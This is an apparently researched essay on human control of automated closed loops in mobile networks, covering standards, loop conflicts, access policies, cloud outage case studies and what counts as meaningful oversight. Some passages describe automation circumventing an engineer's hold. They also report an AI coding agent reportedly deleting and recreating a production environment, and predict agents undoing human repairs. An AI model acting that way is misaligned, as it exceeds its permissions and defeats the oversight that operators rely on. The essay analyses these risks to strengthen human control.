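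A single priority per loop is also too crude for energy saving. Switching a cell off can usually wait for load balancing, but switching one on before the morning commute should take precedence over nearly everything else. The network operator would need to assign priorities to kinds of action, or have the vendor split the loop in two.

Setting priorities also doesn't ensure that the loops' combined actions are safe. If load balancing runs first at 02:00, it finds no crowded cell and does nothing. The energy-saving loop then switches cell A off, and cell B has too many phones until load balancing runs again.

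Network operators faced similar questions with self-organising networks, an earlier generation of automation. In the 3GPP text that iTecSpec reproduces, a monitoring function resolves conflicts between functions that change a setting in different directions, and reports any conflicts it cannot resolve. This reporting is worth keeping. If a system relies on priorities alone, one loop always wins, and engineers may never learn that two loops have been working against each other for weeks.

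### Checks after execution

Some conflicts become visible only after the loops have acted. ETSI's 2021 specification therefore includes an impact assessment to establish whether an unwanted outcome has occurred, which action caused it, and how to undo the damage and avoid a repeat. But ETSI left most of the capabilities for coordinating loops after they act to later work. The service it defined can enable or disable individual actions and list the settings that a loop may change. It has no operation for reporting an impact or reversing an action.

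Finding the cause of a fault is hard when loops act close together. Suppose five loops operate in the same district, and each independently changes something there in 20% of the 15-minute rounds. If one loop's action causes a fault, the chance that at least one of the other four acted in the same round is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. Staggering the loops so that no two act in the same round would make causes much easier to identify, but it would slow each loop down.

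The later documents fill only part of the gap. ETSI's 2023 study proposes that loops measure the *efficiency* and *impact* of their own actions. In its example, a loop moves phones from an overloaded 4G layer to 5G. Efficiency is the share of the chosen phones that moved, and impact is whether the overload ended without a new one appearing on 5G. These measures are sensible, but they may miss harm that the loop does not track. The study also makes recommendations without specifying an interface. In January 2026, ETSI's security work on closed loops still relied on the 2021 specification for its account of coordination.

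### Conflicts between O-RAN applications

The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that specifies open interfaces for radio networks, has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Its near-real-time controller runs applications called xApps, often from different vendors, that adjust the radio network within ten milliseconds to a second. No engineer can approve changes at that speed. O-RAN's architecture distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

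| Kind | In the energy-saving example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications set different power levels for cell B | Compare the requests before execution |
| Indirect | One application lowers A's power and another changes when phones leave B, so both move the boundary between the cells | Use known links between settings, and check performance afterwards |
| Implicit | Saving energy in A worsens video quality in C, for no obvious reason | Watch for unexplained changes after execution |

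ETSI's comparison of action plans works best for direct conflicts, while 3GPP's impact scopes can also reveal indirect ones. Neither helps much with implicit conflicts, because nobody knows in advance which scopes to register.

Testing applications before deployment can help, but developers have mostly tested xApps one at a time. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever et al., 2025) runs applications in a sandbox, records statistics on their behavior, and predicts which ones will conflict and how severely. In experiments on Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator, applications with conflicting goals reduced performance by up to 30%. Even applications with similar goals could reduce throughput by 16%.

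The 16% is the more troubling result for network operators because two applications that are both meant to raise throughput look compatible, whereas conflicting goals are easy to spot in a product description. The percentages come from an emulator and particular applications, so they don't predict losses in a live network, but they show that comparing applications' goals is a poor substitute for comparing their measured behaviour. A vendor's update can change that behaviour, so the operator should repeat the test after each update.

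### Who counts as an authorised consumer

ETSI's 2021 specification reserves its controls for "authorised" consumers without explaining who they are. Under ETSI's specification on ZSM security (ETSI, 2024), an access policy can settle this by stating who may use a service, which operations they may perform, when, from where and for what reason. Access should be denied unless a policy explicitly allows it. In ETSI's examples, a system administrator has full privileges, while a developer can only read logs.

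Consumers include management functions, other companies' systems and web portals acting for administrators, so the night engineer and a city-wide optimisation loop may have the same permission to pause the energy-saving loop. If the network operator wants to treat them differently, it has to write that into its policies.

For the energy-saving model, a network operator might start with these permissions:

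| Consumer | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Night engineer | Pause or deactivate the model, edit plans, switch cells on | Load a new version |
| City-wide loop | Pause the model, lower its savings target | Reactivate it after a person has stopped it |
| Vendor's support staff | Read logs and inference reports | Change anything without a permission that expires |
| Company sharing the masts | Pause switch-offs that affect its own customers | Change the model for other cells |

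Companies that share equipment also have to agree on each other's identities and permissions. ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (2026) warns that management domains may define authorised access differently, which can open security gaps or block legitimate coordination. For example, engineers who have permission to pause a loop on another company's system can't do so if their accounts don't work there.

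### Opposite commands from a person and a loop

Authorisation does not settle conflicts between commands that are both allowed. An engineer's command can conflict with another loop as well as with an activation policy. For example, an engineer might deactivate the energy-saving model at 02:00, and at 02:10 the city-wide loop might detect that the network is missing its savings target and reactivate the model. Both have permission to write activationStatus, so the later command prevails.

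| Question | Position in the ETSI and 3GPP documents |
|---|---|
| May one loop control another? | Yes, within a defined set of aspects |
| May one loop resume another that is paused? | ETSI's 2023 study proposes this for loops in a group |
| May any authorised consumer lift a pause? | ETSI notifies the consumer that enabled the pause point, but does not reserve the right to resume to that consumer |
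| Does a person's command override a loop's? | ETSI's ZSM documents and TS 28.105 set no such rule |
| May a loop reactivate a model that a person deactivated? | They do not forbid it if the loop has the permission |

Technicians who repair electrical machinery have long put a personal lock on the power switch, which normally only the person who attached it may remove. Similarly, when an engineer deactivates a model, the network operator's management system could withdraw every loop's permission to reactivate it and record who placed the hold. ETSI's 2026 report proposes permissions that end automatically when a particular task does, which would suit this purpose, but a report does not oblige vendors to provide them.

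The hold needs an owner at all times. If the engineer goes home at 06:30, a named colleague should take it over. The hold should also have a review time, when the system alerts the owner. The system should not automatically reactivate the model at that time, because there may still be a good reason for a forgotten hold.

Blocking the model's reactivation may not be enough to keep the cells on. In an example in ETSI's 2026 report, a superior loop isolates a subordinate loop that is no longer trusted and gives its work to another. A city-wide loop could respond similarly to the engineer's hold by passing the savings target to a second energy-saving loop that covers the same street. The cells would then go off again, even though no software had disobeyed a command. The engineer's hold should therefore cover the effect as well as the model, for example by specifying that "no loop may switch off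 these six cells".

One argument against letting a person's command always prevail is that the engineer may be wrong, or may have stopped the model at 02:00 and forgotten that 40 cells are still off at 05:15. A rule that blocks every automated command would then prevent another loop from restoring coverage. For energy saving, the better rule is that a person's stop command blocks any loop from removing service but still allows commands that restore it. An engineer who needs a cell to stay off, for example because a technician is working on its antenna, should have to use a separate maintenance lock that blocks all commands. Load balancing has no comparable action that is clearly safe, so the engineer's command should stand until a person changes it.

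### Attacks on the control interface

Anyone who can pause a loop can do harm by pausing it at the wrong moment. ETSI's 2026 threat analysis describes attackers who impersonate an authorised consumer, or who intercept and alter a pause or resume message. Since such a message may carry instructions for subordinate loops, one false message could affect many of them. An attacker might also pose as a superior loop to obtain action plans, or tamper with a loop's goal so that the loop itself causes damage.

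ETSI's countermeasures include strong authentication, protection of messages against alteration, and permissions limited to what each role requires. These measures matter as much for stopping a loop as for starting one, because an attacker could pause the energy-saving loop just before the morning commute. Network operators may overlook this risk and leave the stop control lightly protected because stopping seems safe.

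The report also proposes giving each loop a trust score. In its example, a loop with three anomaly alerts in a day, slow responses and a known software vulnerability scores 40 out of 100, and the superior loop moves it to a quarantined part of the network. A loop that scores 90 takes over its work. This could contain a real attack within seconds, but an attacker who can create false anomalies could also use it to have a healthy loop removed. A network operator could reasonably let the score trigger a short pause automatically and require a person to approve anything longer.

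ETSI has yet to specify much of this protection. It lists access control designed for closed loops, and the details of trust evaluation, as future work. It also says it may refine or drop its proposed capabilities.

### Reconstructing who switched what

After a fault, investigators have three main kinds of record to work from. ETSI requires a log of the actions that loops take. Its security specification calls for another log of who accessed which service, at what time, from where and with what result, which includes refused requests. The inference history in TS 28.105 covers the model's outputs. Suppose the records for cell 57 look like this:

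| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:15:04 | Inference history | The model proposes to switch cell 57 off |
| 02:15:40 | Access log | The energy-management system pauses the loop |
| 02:16:10 | Access log | The energy-management system resumes the loop |
| 02:16:12 | Action log | The loop switches cell 57 off |

These entries do not show who made the decision. An engineer may have sent both commands through the energy-management system, or may have paused the loop through it before the system resumed the loop automatically. The access log names only the consumer, which is the same in both cases. Each command therefore has to identify the person or automatic rule behind it. If the loop continued because a time limit expired, the log should record that nobody answered.

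The clocks also have to agree. If the clock behind the action log were 40 seconds slow, its entry would read 02:15:32, and the loop would appear to have switched the cell off before anyone paused it. Attaching a case number to the model's proposal and copying it into every later record would link the entries even when the times were slightly wrong. The records should also include the model's version, the state of the cell before and after the command, any edits to the plan, and the settings of other loops that acted nearby.

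ETSI recommends that network operators be able to choose how long to keep closed-loop logs. Storage gives them little reason to delete the logs early. The energy-saving model makes 2,880 decisions a night, or about 1.05 million a year. At one kilobyte per decision, a year of logs takes about one gigabyte, although keeping all the input data would take more.

A more serious risk is that someone changes the records. ETSI's 2026 report notes that tampering with logs can hide an attack or mislead a loop that uses them as data. It suggests digital signatures and ledgers that nobody can alter. An administrator with full privileges over every service could otherwise edit the record of their own commands, so the network operator should keep a copy under a separate team's control. That team could test the records each month by choosing a few cells that went off at night and trying to establish from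 the logs alone who or what switched them off and who could have prevented it.

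## What network outages show about stopping automation

Most detailed public accounts of engineers stopping faulty automation come from internet and cloud companies. Mobile network operators seem to publish much less. The best-documented recent cases are four outages in 2025: one at Google Cloud, one at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and two at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other organisations' websites. Only one involved a machine-learning model, and that model did not make a bad decision. The outages are therefore poor evidence of how models fail, but they are much more useful for studying how stop controls fail, because the engineers used the same kinds of switch, bypass and rollback that a network operator would use on a model.

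| Outage | What went wrong | Machine-learning model? | Stop control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Software that checks customers' quotas crashed | No | Emergency switch for one feature | Worked, after 40 minutes |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | Automation emptied an address record | No | Repair by hand, then a worldwide shutdown of the automation | Worked, but other systems took hours to recover |
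| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A bot-detection model's input file was too large | Yes | Bypass for two services, then a return to the old file | The bypass helped in part, and the old file ended most errors |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Traffic software crashed when staff turned off a test tool | No | Kill switch for filtering rules | Set off the outage |

### A faulty input file for a bot-detection model

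Cloudflare uses a model to score each web request on whether a person or a bot sent it. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. Software regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to the whole network. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features. The new file exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200, and the software crashed.

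| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' websites start to show errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the fault |
| 13:05 | Two services bypass the current traffic software, and the errors decrease |
| 13:37 | Engineers concentrate on restoring an earlier file |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
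| 14:30 | A correct file is in place, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The diagnosis took two hours partly because the fault came and went. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack. Freezing the file at the start would have kept the network either up or down, which would have been easier to interpret. An engineer who sees a closed loop behaving erratically has the same reason to stop its automatic updates before knowing the cause.

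The bypass at 13:05 moved the two services to an older version of the traffic software. This was only a partial fallback, because the older version read the same faulty file as the main system. It did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many real people.

Cloudflare had no quick way to turn off bot scoring and let traffic through without it. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, promised more global kill switches for features. By spring 2026 Cloudflare had also made the software reject a file it cannot read and keep using the previous one. If there is no previous file, traffic passes without a score. For this kind of fault, the automatic fallback is better than a kill switch because it doesn't depend on an engineer finding the cause. The software that runs the energy-saving model could follow the same rule, leaving every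 cell on if it has no valid file.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change to inspect a larger part of each request, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and staff decided to turn it off because it had no effect on customers. They used a kill switch for filtering rules, which takes effect across the whole network within seconds.

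According to Cloudflare (2025), the command went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached every server by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the command at 09:11, and service was back at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

The staff had used this kill switch several times before and followed the written procedure. But they had never applied it to an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, and later code crashed when it tried to read the results that the second set would have produced. The error had been in the code for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary by an incident researcher, discusses the outage as a case of harm from a system meant to improve reliability.

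The same thing could happen in a closed loop. Suppose the load-balancing model reads the energy-saving model's traffic forecasts from the shared store. If an engineer deactivates the energy-saving model, the load-balancing model will have no forecast for the next round, and its designers may not have considered that case. A test of the off switch therefore has to include everything that uses the model's output.

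Cloudflare rolled out the new feature carefully but turned off the old tool everywhere at once, presumably because switching something off seemed harmless. An emergency stop has to be fast, but this was not an emergency, and a trial on a few servers would probably have exposed the error. Cloudflare has since built a system that introduces such settings gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. In the energy-saving example, an engineer who has a few minutes could deactivate the model at two of the 30 base stations, check that nothing else has failed, and then deactivate the rest.

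### An emergency switch that took 40 minutes

Google's stop control worked during its June outage, according to the company's report, which its customer Ventrata republished in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google added a feature to the software that checks whether each request is within the customer's quota. The feature had a "red button" to turn it off but no feature flag, a setting that lets engineers enable new code for a few users at a time. Google installed the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during this rollout because only a certain kind of policy could trigger it.

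At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy that contained blank fields. The database copied it to every region within seconds, and the quota software crashed worldwide. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40.

Three quarters of that time passed after the engineers knew what to turn off. So a network operator that asks a vendor whether a model has an off switch should also ask how long it takes to work.

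Google froze changes to the quota software after the outage. It promised to put every change to critical software behind a flag that is off by default, and to distribute global data in steps. 3GPP's activationStatus has no such default and can start in either state.

### Stale plans and a useful stop at AWS

The AWS outage began in software that keeps internet addresses up to date. In closed-loop terms, the decision stage is a component called the Planner, which regularly writes plans that assign traffic to servers. The execution stage is three copies of another component, the Enactor, which carry out those plans.

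According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one Enactor, a program that applies plans for address records, was unusually slow on the night of 19 October. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the clean-up deleted. At 23:48 Pacific time, this left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, with an empty address record and the automation unable to apply any further plan. Engineers identified the problem at 00:38 and had restored the record by hand by 02:25.

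The slow Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was the newest. Releasing a paused action plan too late carries the same danger. The check has to come immediately before each change.

AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add safeguards. Existing address records keep working without them, so stopping them was safe for a time. AWS did not explain how its staff would maintain hundreds of thousands of records in the meantime.

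The second time engineers stopped automation during the same outage is a better model for network operators. Load balancers at AWS spread traffic over many servers, and automatic health checks remove servers that seem faulty. That morning the checks failed on healthy servers whose network settings had not yet arrived, so the automation kept removing capacity that customers needed. Monitoring detected this at 06:52. At 09:36 engineers disabled the automatic removal, the healthy servers returned to service, and the connection errors ended. The engineers turned automatic removal back on at 14:09, after the underlying problem was over.

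AWS engineers had disabled one harmful action and left the load balancers running. An engineer could similarly stop a mobile network's energy-saving loop from switching cells off while still letting it switch them on. AWS also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer may remove through the harmful action. Capping the number of cells that the loop may switch off in one round would give a mobile network similar protection.

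### Engineers locked out of their own tools

A stop control is useless if nobody can reach it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both Cloudflare outages. In November, customers who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's dashboard also could not change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed.

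The other two companies had the same weakness. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down its status page, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. Many services that were already running continued to work, but BTW Media notes that customers had trouble inspecting, changing or recovering them. At AWS, engineers had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery. AWS had a similar problem in a December 2021 outage, when monitoring and authorisation services were on the internal network involved in the failure (AWS, 2021).

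Backup systems can also fail in ways their designers did not expect. The AWS support site moved to another region during the October outage, as planned. It could also bypass an account-data system that did not respond, but that system returned wrong answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers until 02:40.

The engineer on duty for a mobile network may be working from home and connecting through a phone on that same network. If the model switches off the only cell in the street, the engineer loses access to the system needed to stop it. Network operators can reduce this risk with a separate connection to the management system and emergency accounts that work when the central login does not. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had set up backup access to 18 key services and given it to more people. Emergency accounts need strong protection because an attacker could use them too.

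A rule inside each base station can work without a connection. For example, a base station could switch its own cells on after 30 minutes without a message from the management system. The delay should vary a little between sites so that the 40 cells do not all return at once.

### Recovery after the stop

| Outage | Time until engineers removed or reversed the fault | Time until full recovery |
|---|---|---|
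| Cloudflare, 5 December | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Google Cloud | 40 minutes | Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes, and longer for some databases |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |

Recovery was almost immediate on 5 December, probably because the crash left little to repair. In the other three outages, restoring service created new problems. Google's quota software restarted everywhere at once and overloaded the database it reads from, so engineers had to slow the restarts in the largest regions. At AWS, a system that manages physical servers had to renew its connection to each one. There were so many servers that the attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited new work and restarted parts of the system.

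The usual protection is to spread out the attempts. Suppose a failure disconnects 6,000 phones and the core network can register 100 a second. If all the phones try in the first second, 5,900 fail, and if those phones all retry together, the overload continues. If each phone instead waits for a random time of up to two minutes, about 50 try each second and the network can register them all. Engineers call this method randomised exponential backoff when the waiting time also grows after each failure, and Google's quota software lacked it.

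AT&T's outage in February 2024 is the closest case to the energy-saving example because it happened in a mobile network, although no machine-learning model is known to have been involved. Tech.co's *The Real Reason Behind the AT&T Outage That Blocked 92M Calls* reports that an employee misconfigured one network element, which made the network enter a protection mode. This automatic mode was itself a kind of stop, and it was very disruptive. The outage lasted 12 hours. According to BTW Media's account of the US regulator's investigation, undoing the change did not promptly restore service because the recovery systems could not handle so many phones registering again.

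Microsoft took even longer to recover from an outage on 12 and 13 November 2026, when most users of its email service lost access to their mailboxes. The company ruled out AI as a cause. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in gateway servers, which pass traffic to the email service. The defect appeared when some servers were out of service, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North American demand was at its peak.

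IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that the Teams traffic had moved automatically at 01:07 UTC and that the outage began at 16:20. As servers failed, other automation sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. The impact ended at 16:10 the next day.

Microsoft had rollback tools and feature flags, but they could not quickly reverse a change that was more than three months old, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Engineers had to write a new update. At first, waiting traffic overloaded the servers that came back, and they failed again. A network operator that keeps only last month's version of a model could have the same problem, because a defect may be present in several versions before unusual traffic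 reveals it. Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and changes to how it redistributes traffic, and has set a target of resolving such incidents within an hour.

### Testing the stop

The kill switch of 5 December had worked before, so experience with a control is no guarantee. Regular tests still make a large difference. Suppose a stop control breaks unnoticed once every two years on average, for instance because a password expires, and only a test reveals this. If engineers repair it after each test and the need for it arises at a random time, the chance that it is broken when they need it is

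1 − (1 − e^(−x)) / x

where x is the time between tests divided by the average time until the control breaks. With a test every year, x is 0.5 and the chance is about 21%. With a monthly test it falls to about 2%.

The formula assumes that a test would find any fault, but a monthly test of Cloudflare's switch on ordinary rules would have passed every time and missed the fault. The network operator should list everything each control can stop, by type, and test the control on every type, including the rare ones. For the energy-saving loop, that means stopping it while cells are off, halfway through a plan, and with the load-balancing loop both running and paused.

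People need practice too. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff took part in a drill of the company's emergency access procedures. Cloudflare believes its changes would have prevented both of its 2025 outages. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how the network will cope with different faults. On 20 February 2026, while the changes were still under way, Cloudflare had another outage in which some customers' routes to the internet disappeared.

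Testing a stop or fallback carries its own risk. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collects reports that systems at the backup site of Workday, a payroll software company, unexpectedly wrote to the company's live databases on 13 November 2026. One headline attributes the outage to a backup test. Before such a test, a network operator should confirm that the backup system cannot change anything outside the test area.

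### Incidents with AI agents

No network operator appears to have published a detailed account of a telecom outage caused by a model or an AI agent. This is weak reassurance, because agents are new to telecom networks. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, November 2026) described operators as still working to develop and deploy agents, with trust as an open problem.

The closest case comes from cloud computing. In December 2025, AWS engineers reportedly let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. An outage of about 13 hours followed, according to Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The newspaper's sources blamed the agent for deleting and recreating the system's environment, while Amazon called the outage a brief event and blamed user error. The agent may have had too much permission, which would fit both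 accounts. Without a published timeline, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether anyone tried to stop the agent or how quickly it responded.

A telecom failure on 13 November 2026 led the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to stop flight departures nationwide. Its communications network had received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The failure had no known connection with AI, although some people suspected one. *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that blocking two sites helped to stabilise the network, and that the FAA also disabled a broadcasting function on its new routers. The engineers could take these steps before they had found the root cause, which is a strong argument for controls that can isolate one site.

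AI agents could make automation harder to stop. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* predicts outages in which agents keep trying to repair a fault, make it worse, and undo the work of the people who take over. The AWS health checks already removed healthy servers repeatedly without any AI, and an agent could do the same with a wider choice of actions. When an engineer stops an agent, the hold should therefore block the repair as well as the agent, as with a loop, so that a second agent or a restarted copy cannot continue it.

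### Gaps in the published record

Companies choose which outages to describe. AWS's list of post-event summaries has only seven entries from August 2019 to October 2025. Hochstein counted nine outages that made the news in six days of November 2026, but found almost nothing about what had failed in several of them, including those at United Airlines and Marriott.

Detailed reports leave things out too. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, points out that the AWS summary did not address why the October outage took so long to resolve. Companies' accounts can also change. Microsoft first attributed its missing server capacity to an unrelated problem and later to planned maintenance. Cloudflare's December plan put the November outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but the company's timeline shows about three hours between the first errors and the main recovery.

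The most serious gap in the published cases is the lack of information on stops that worked. If engineers use a kill switch 100 times and three attempts cause outages, the public may read about only those three. The published cases can therefore show how a stop fails, but not how often. A network operator can measure its own failure rate by recording every stop, including the uneventful ones, and noting when the command was given, when it took effect and when service returned to normal.

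## Do these controls give human oversight?

A network operator that can deactivate, pause, schedule, bypass and divert a model may conclude that people oversee its decisions. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. When the model makes a bad decision, a person learns of it in time.
2. The person can tell that the decision is bad.
3. The person has the authority to intervene and a control that works.
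4. Using the control leaves the network safer.

The controls that ETSI lists as examples mostly provide only one part of human oversight, a control that works. The other parts depend on monitoring, staffing, company policy and the fallback.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a person learns of half of all bad decisions in time and recognises 70% of those as bad. In 95% of these cases the person has the authority and a working control, and in 90% of the resulting interventions the network ends up safer. The share of bad decisions that people correct is then

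0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

A flawless control with unquestioned authority would raise this figure from 30% to only about 32%. Better monitoring that alerted a person to 80% of bad decisions in time would raise it to 48%. A network operator who can fund only one improvement should probably not choose to improve the stop button.

### Testing the premises

A person can prevent the harm from an automated decision only if they can notice, judge and reverse the decision before the harm occurs. Suppose a decision switches off cell 57 at 02:15 and the first complaint arrives 20 minutes later. If the engineer needs five minutes to trace the cause and the cell takes four to restart, coverage returns at 02:44, which is before the morning commute but too late for someone who tried to call an ambulance at 02:20.

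Nobody can follow 2,880 decisions a night, especially when a cell that is off produces no measurements. When harm builds up slowly, as with wasted electricity, people don't need to hear about every bad decision, as long as they notice the pattern and correct the model. But if a single decision can do serious harm, any alert will come too late, so the network operator needs a limit that prevents the decision.

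Recognising a bad decision is hard because people often accept a wrong suggestion even when they have the information to reject it, as studies of pilots and radiologists have shown. An engineer can avoid some of these errors by checking a simple fact, such as whether a cell is on the protected list, instead of trying to forecast better than the model.

But an engineer can't always judge a decision by checking facts. Suppose the model correctly forecasts that three phones will need cell 57, but switches the cell off anyway because the savings target is high, and three people lose coverage. Whether the decision was bad depends on how much coverage the network operator is willing to give up for the saving. The engineer can't determine that from the screen, so somebody has to write down the standard beforehand.

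Even an engineer with permission to stop the model will hesitate to do so if they must defend every lost euro at the next morning's meeting. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a related danger, that the blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little real control over it. A stop control that is slow, or that fails as Cloudflare's kill switch did, would put the night engineer in that position. Still, this premise is the easiest to secure, because regular tests, clear purchase contracts and a rule that nobody is punished for a stop made in good faith would meet most of its requirements.

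Whether a stop makes the network safer depends on the loop. A prepared stop of the energy-saving loop nearly always helps coverage, but a badly timed pause in load balancing can harm it. Claims about human oversight must therefore be specific to each loop.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that people can correct the model's decisions. An engineer can catch every wrong switch-off without reviewing the savings target they work under, which someone else chose, perhaps years ago.

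### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People can be involved in an automated decision in at least three ways, and the phrase "human in the loop" is often used for all of them.

| Involvement | In the example | What it relies on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | An engineer accepts or rejects every plan before execution | Time and independent judgement | Engineers fall behind or approve by habit |
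| Supervising with power to intervene | The loop acts, and an engineer watches alerts and can stop it | Alerts that reveal the harm | The harm is quick or invisible |
| Setting goals and limits | Managers set the savings target and list the cells that must stay on | Foresight | A case arises that nobody listed |

Pausing and diversion support human approval, and deactivation supports supervision. Scheduling and bypass are mostly ways to set limits. A network operator can combine them, for example by letting the automated loop run under supervision in the suburbs but having an engineer approve any change near a hospital.

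Standards bodies have done less on the first two than the vocabulary suggests. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecommunications agency, ran a focus group on autonomous networks. The group's closing list of unsolved problems, *Gap analysis for autonomous networks* (2024), includes the level and mechanisms of supervision. The group had discussed arrangements in which a model or a human takes part in a loop as a "peer", but the messages that peers should exchange were "still to be studied". It suggested comparing tightly coupled supervision with looser forms, in which the system might only ask for comments on a change it is making. The messages alone would not show whether a person was being asked for approval or only for comments, and a person who doesn't respond to a request for comments has not approved the change.

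### Approval as a stage on the way to autonomy

Many people in the industry expect approval to disappear. In *The recently released ETSI ZSM specification on closed-loop enablers* (2021), Nurit Sprecher, then vice chair of the ZSM group, explained that the specification lets human operators supervise closed loops, and predicted that the need for supervision will diminish as loops run safely and trust grows. A pause point suits this approach well because an engineer can enable it for a new loop and disable it once the plans have proved sound. In its specification on AI, ETSI likewise starts from the position that the operator's involvement in management tasks must be reduced, and expects people to move towards writing goals and requirements.

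The best-known scale for this progress comes from TM Forum, an association of telecom companies, and has six levels, from 0 to 5. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), TM Forum scores five things at each level: awareness of what is happening, analysis, decision, execution, and *intent*, the goal the system is to meet.

| Level | What the system does | What it leaves to people |
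|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helps with monitoring | Operation and maintenance by hand |
| 3 | Assists with decisions | Oversight of those decisions |
| 4 | Awareness, analysis, decision and execution, in selected scenarios | A share in setting goals, and cases outside the standard flow |
| 5 | All of this and setting its own goals, in all scenarios | No part in operation |

A company reaches Level 4 for a specific job in a specific part of its network. In June 2026 the operator NBN Co and Ericsson earned Australia's first Level 4 validation, for one service in fixed wireless broadband. Their system handles a weather condition in which the atmosphere bends radio signals. It predicts the degradation, finds the cause and applies a fix, with automatic rollback, and no person intervenes "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News points out that readers of such claims should ask how often events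 fall outside the standard flow and who is on duty when they do.

By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, and 81% of operators aimed for Level 4 or above by 2030. Operators are less advanced when assessed as whole companies. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* cites TM Forum's finding that most operators are between Levels 2 and 3, and only about a fifth of those surveyed put themselves at Level 3 or above. The research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found that none had removed human review of exceptions.

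There are stronger reasons to drop human approval than saving money, although TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, a survey of 125 people at 80 companies, found lower operating costs among the top motives. TM Forum also attributes the overwhelming majority of network outages to human error while making changes. If that is right, every manual step risks causing an outage. Once a model is right more often than its reviewer on the cases the reviewer sees, requiring approval makes the average decision worse as well as slower. Keeping approval would then mean accepting more lost coverage in exchange for the reassurance that a person had approved each change.

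That is a good argument against routine approval, but not against supervision or limits. TM Forum is referring to errors people make when they configure equipment. Stopping a loop is a different job, and the fact that people mistype settings is weak evidence about whether they stop loops wisely.

Sprecher's prediction also concerns how much people will trust the loops, and trust can grow for poor reasons. People will come to trust a model that wrongly switches off cells if nobody in those streets complains. If the network operator reduces supervision as trust grows, it also loses the means of finding out that the trust was misplaced. Leaving randomly chosen cells on as a test gives the operator a better basis for trust than a year without complaints, and the test should continue after approval has ended.

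### Decisions that stay with people

The opposing view is that people should make some decisions however good the model's record is. The three main arguments for it support different kinds of human involvement.

Accountability is the most familiar reason for human oversight. When a street loses coverage during an emergency, someone has to be able to explain why and answer for it, and software cannot. But this does not require a person to approve every decision. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A tired engineer who approves 24 plans a night without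 understanding them could not meet the second condition, but a manager who sets the limits for the energy-saving model and knows how it tends to fail could meet it.

Rare events are a better reason to doubt the record itself. Suppose one night in 1,000 brings a flood or similar emergency, when people need cells that are normally empty. The chance that a given year includes at least one such night is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. So the model can make more than a million good decisions in a year and probably still have no record from an emergency, when its decisions matter most.

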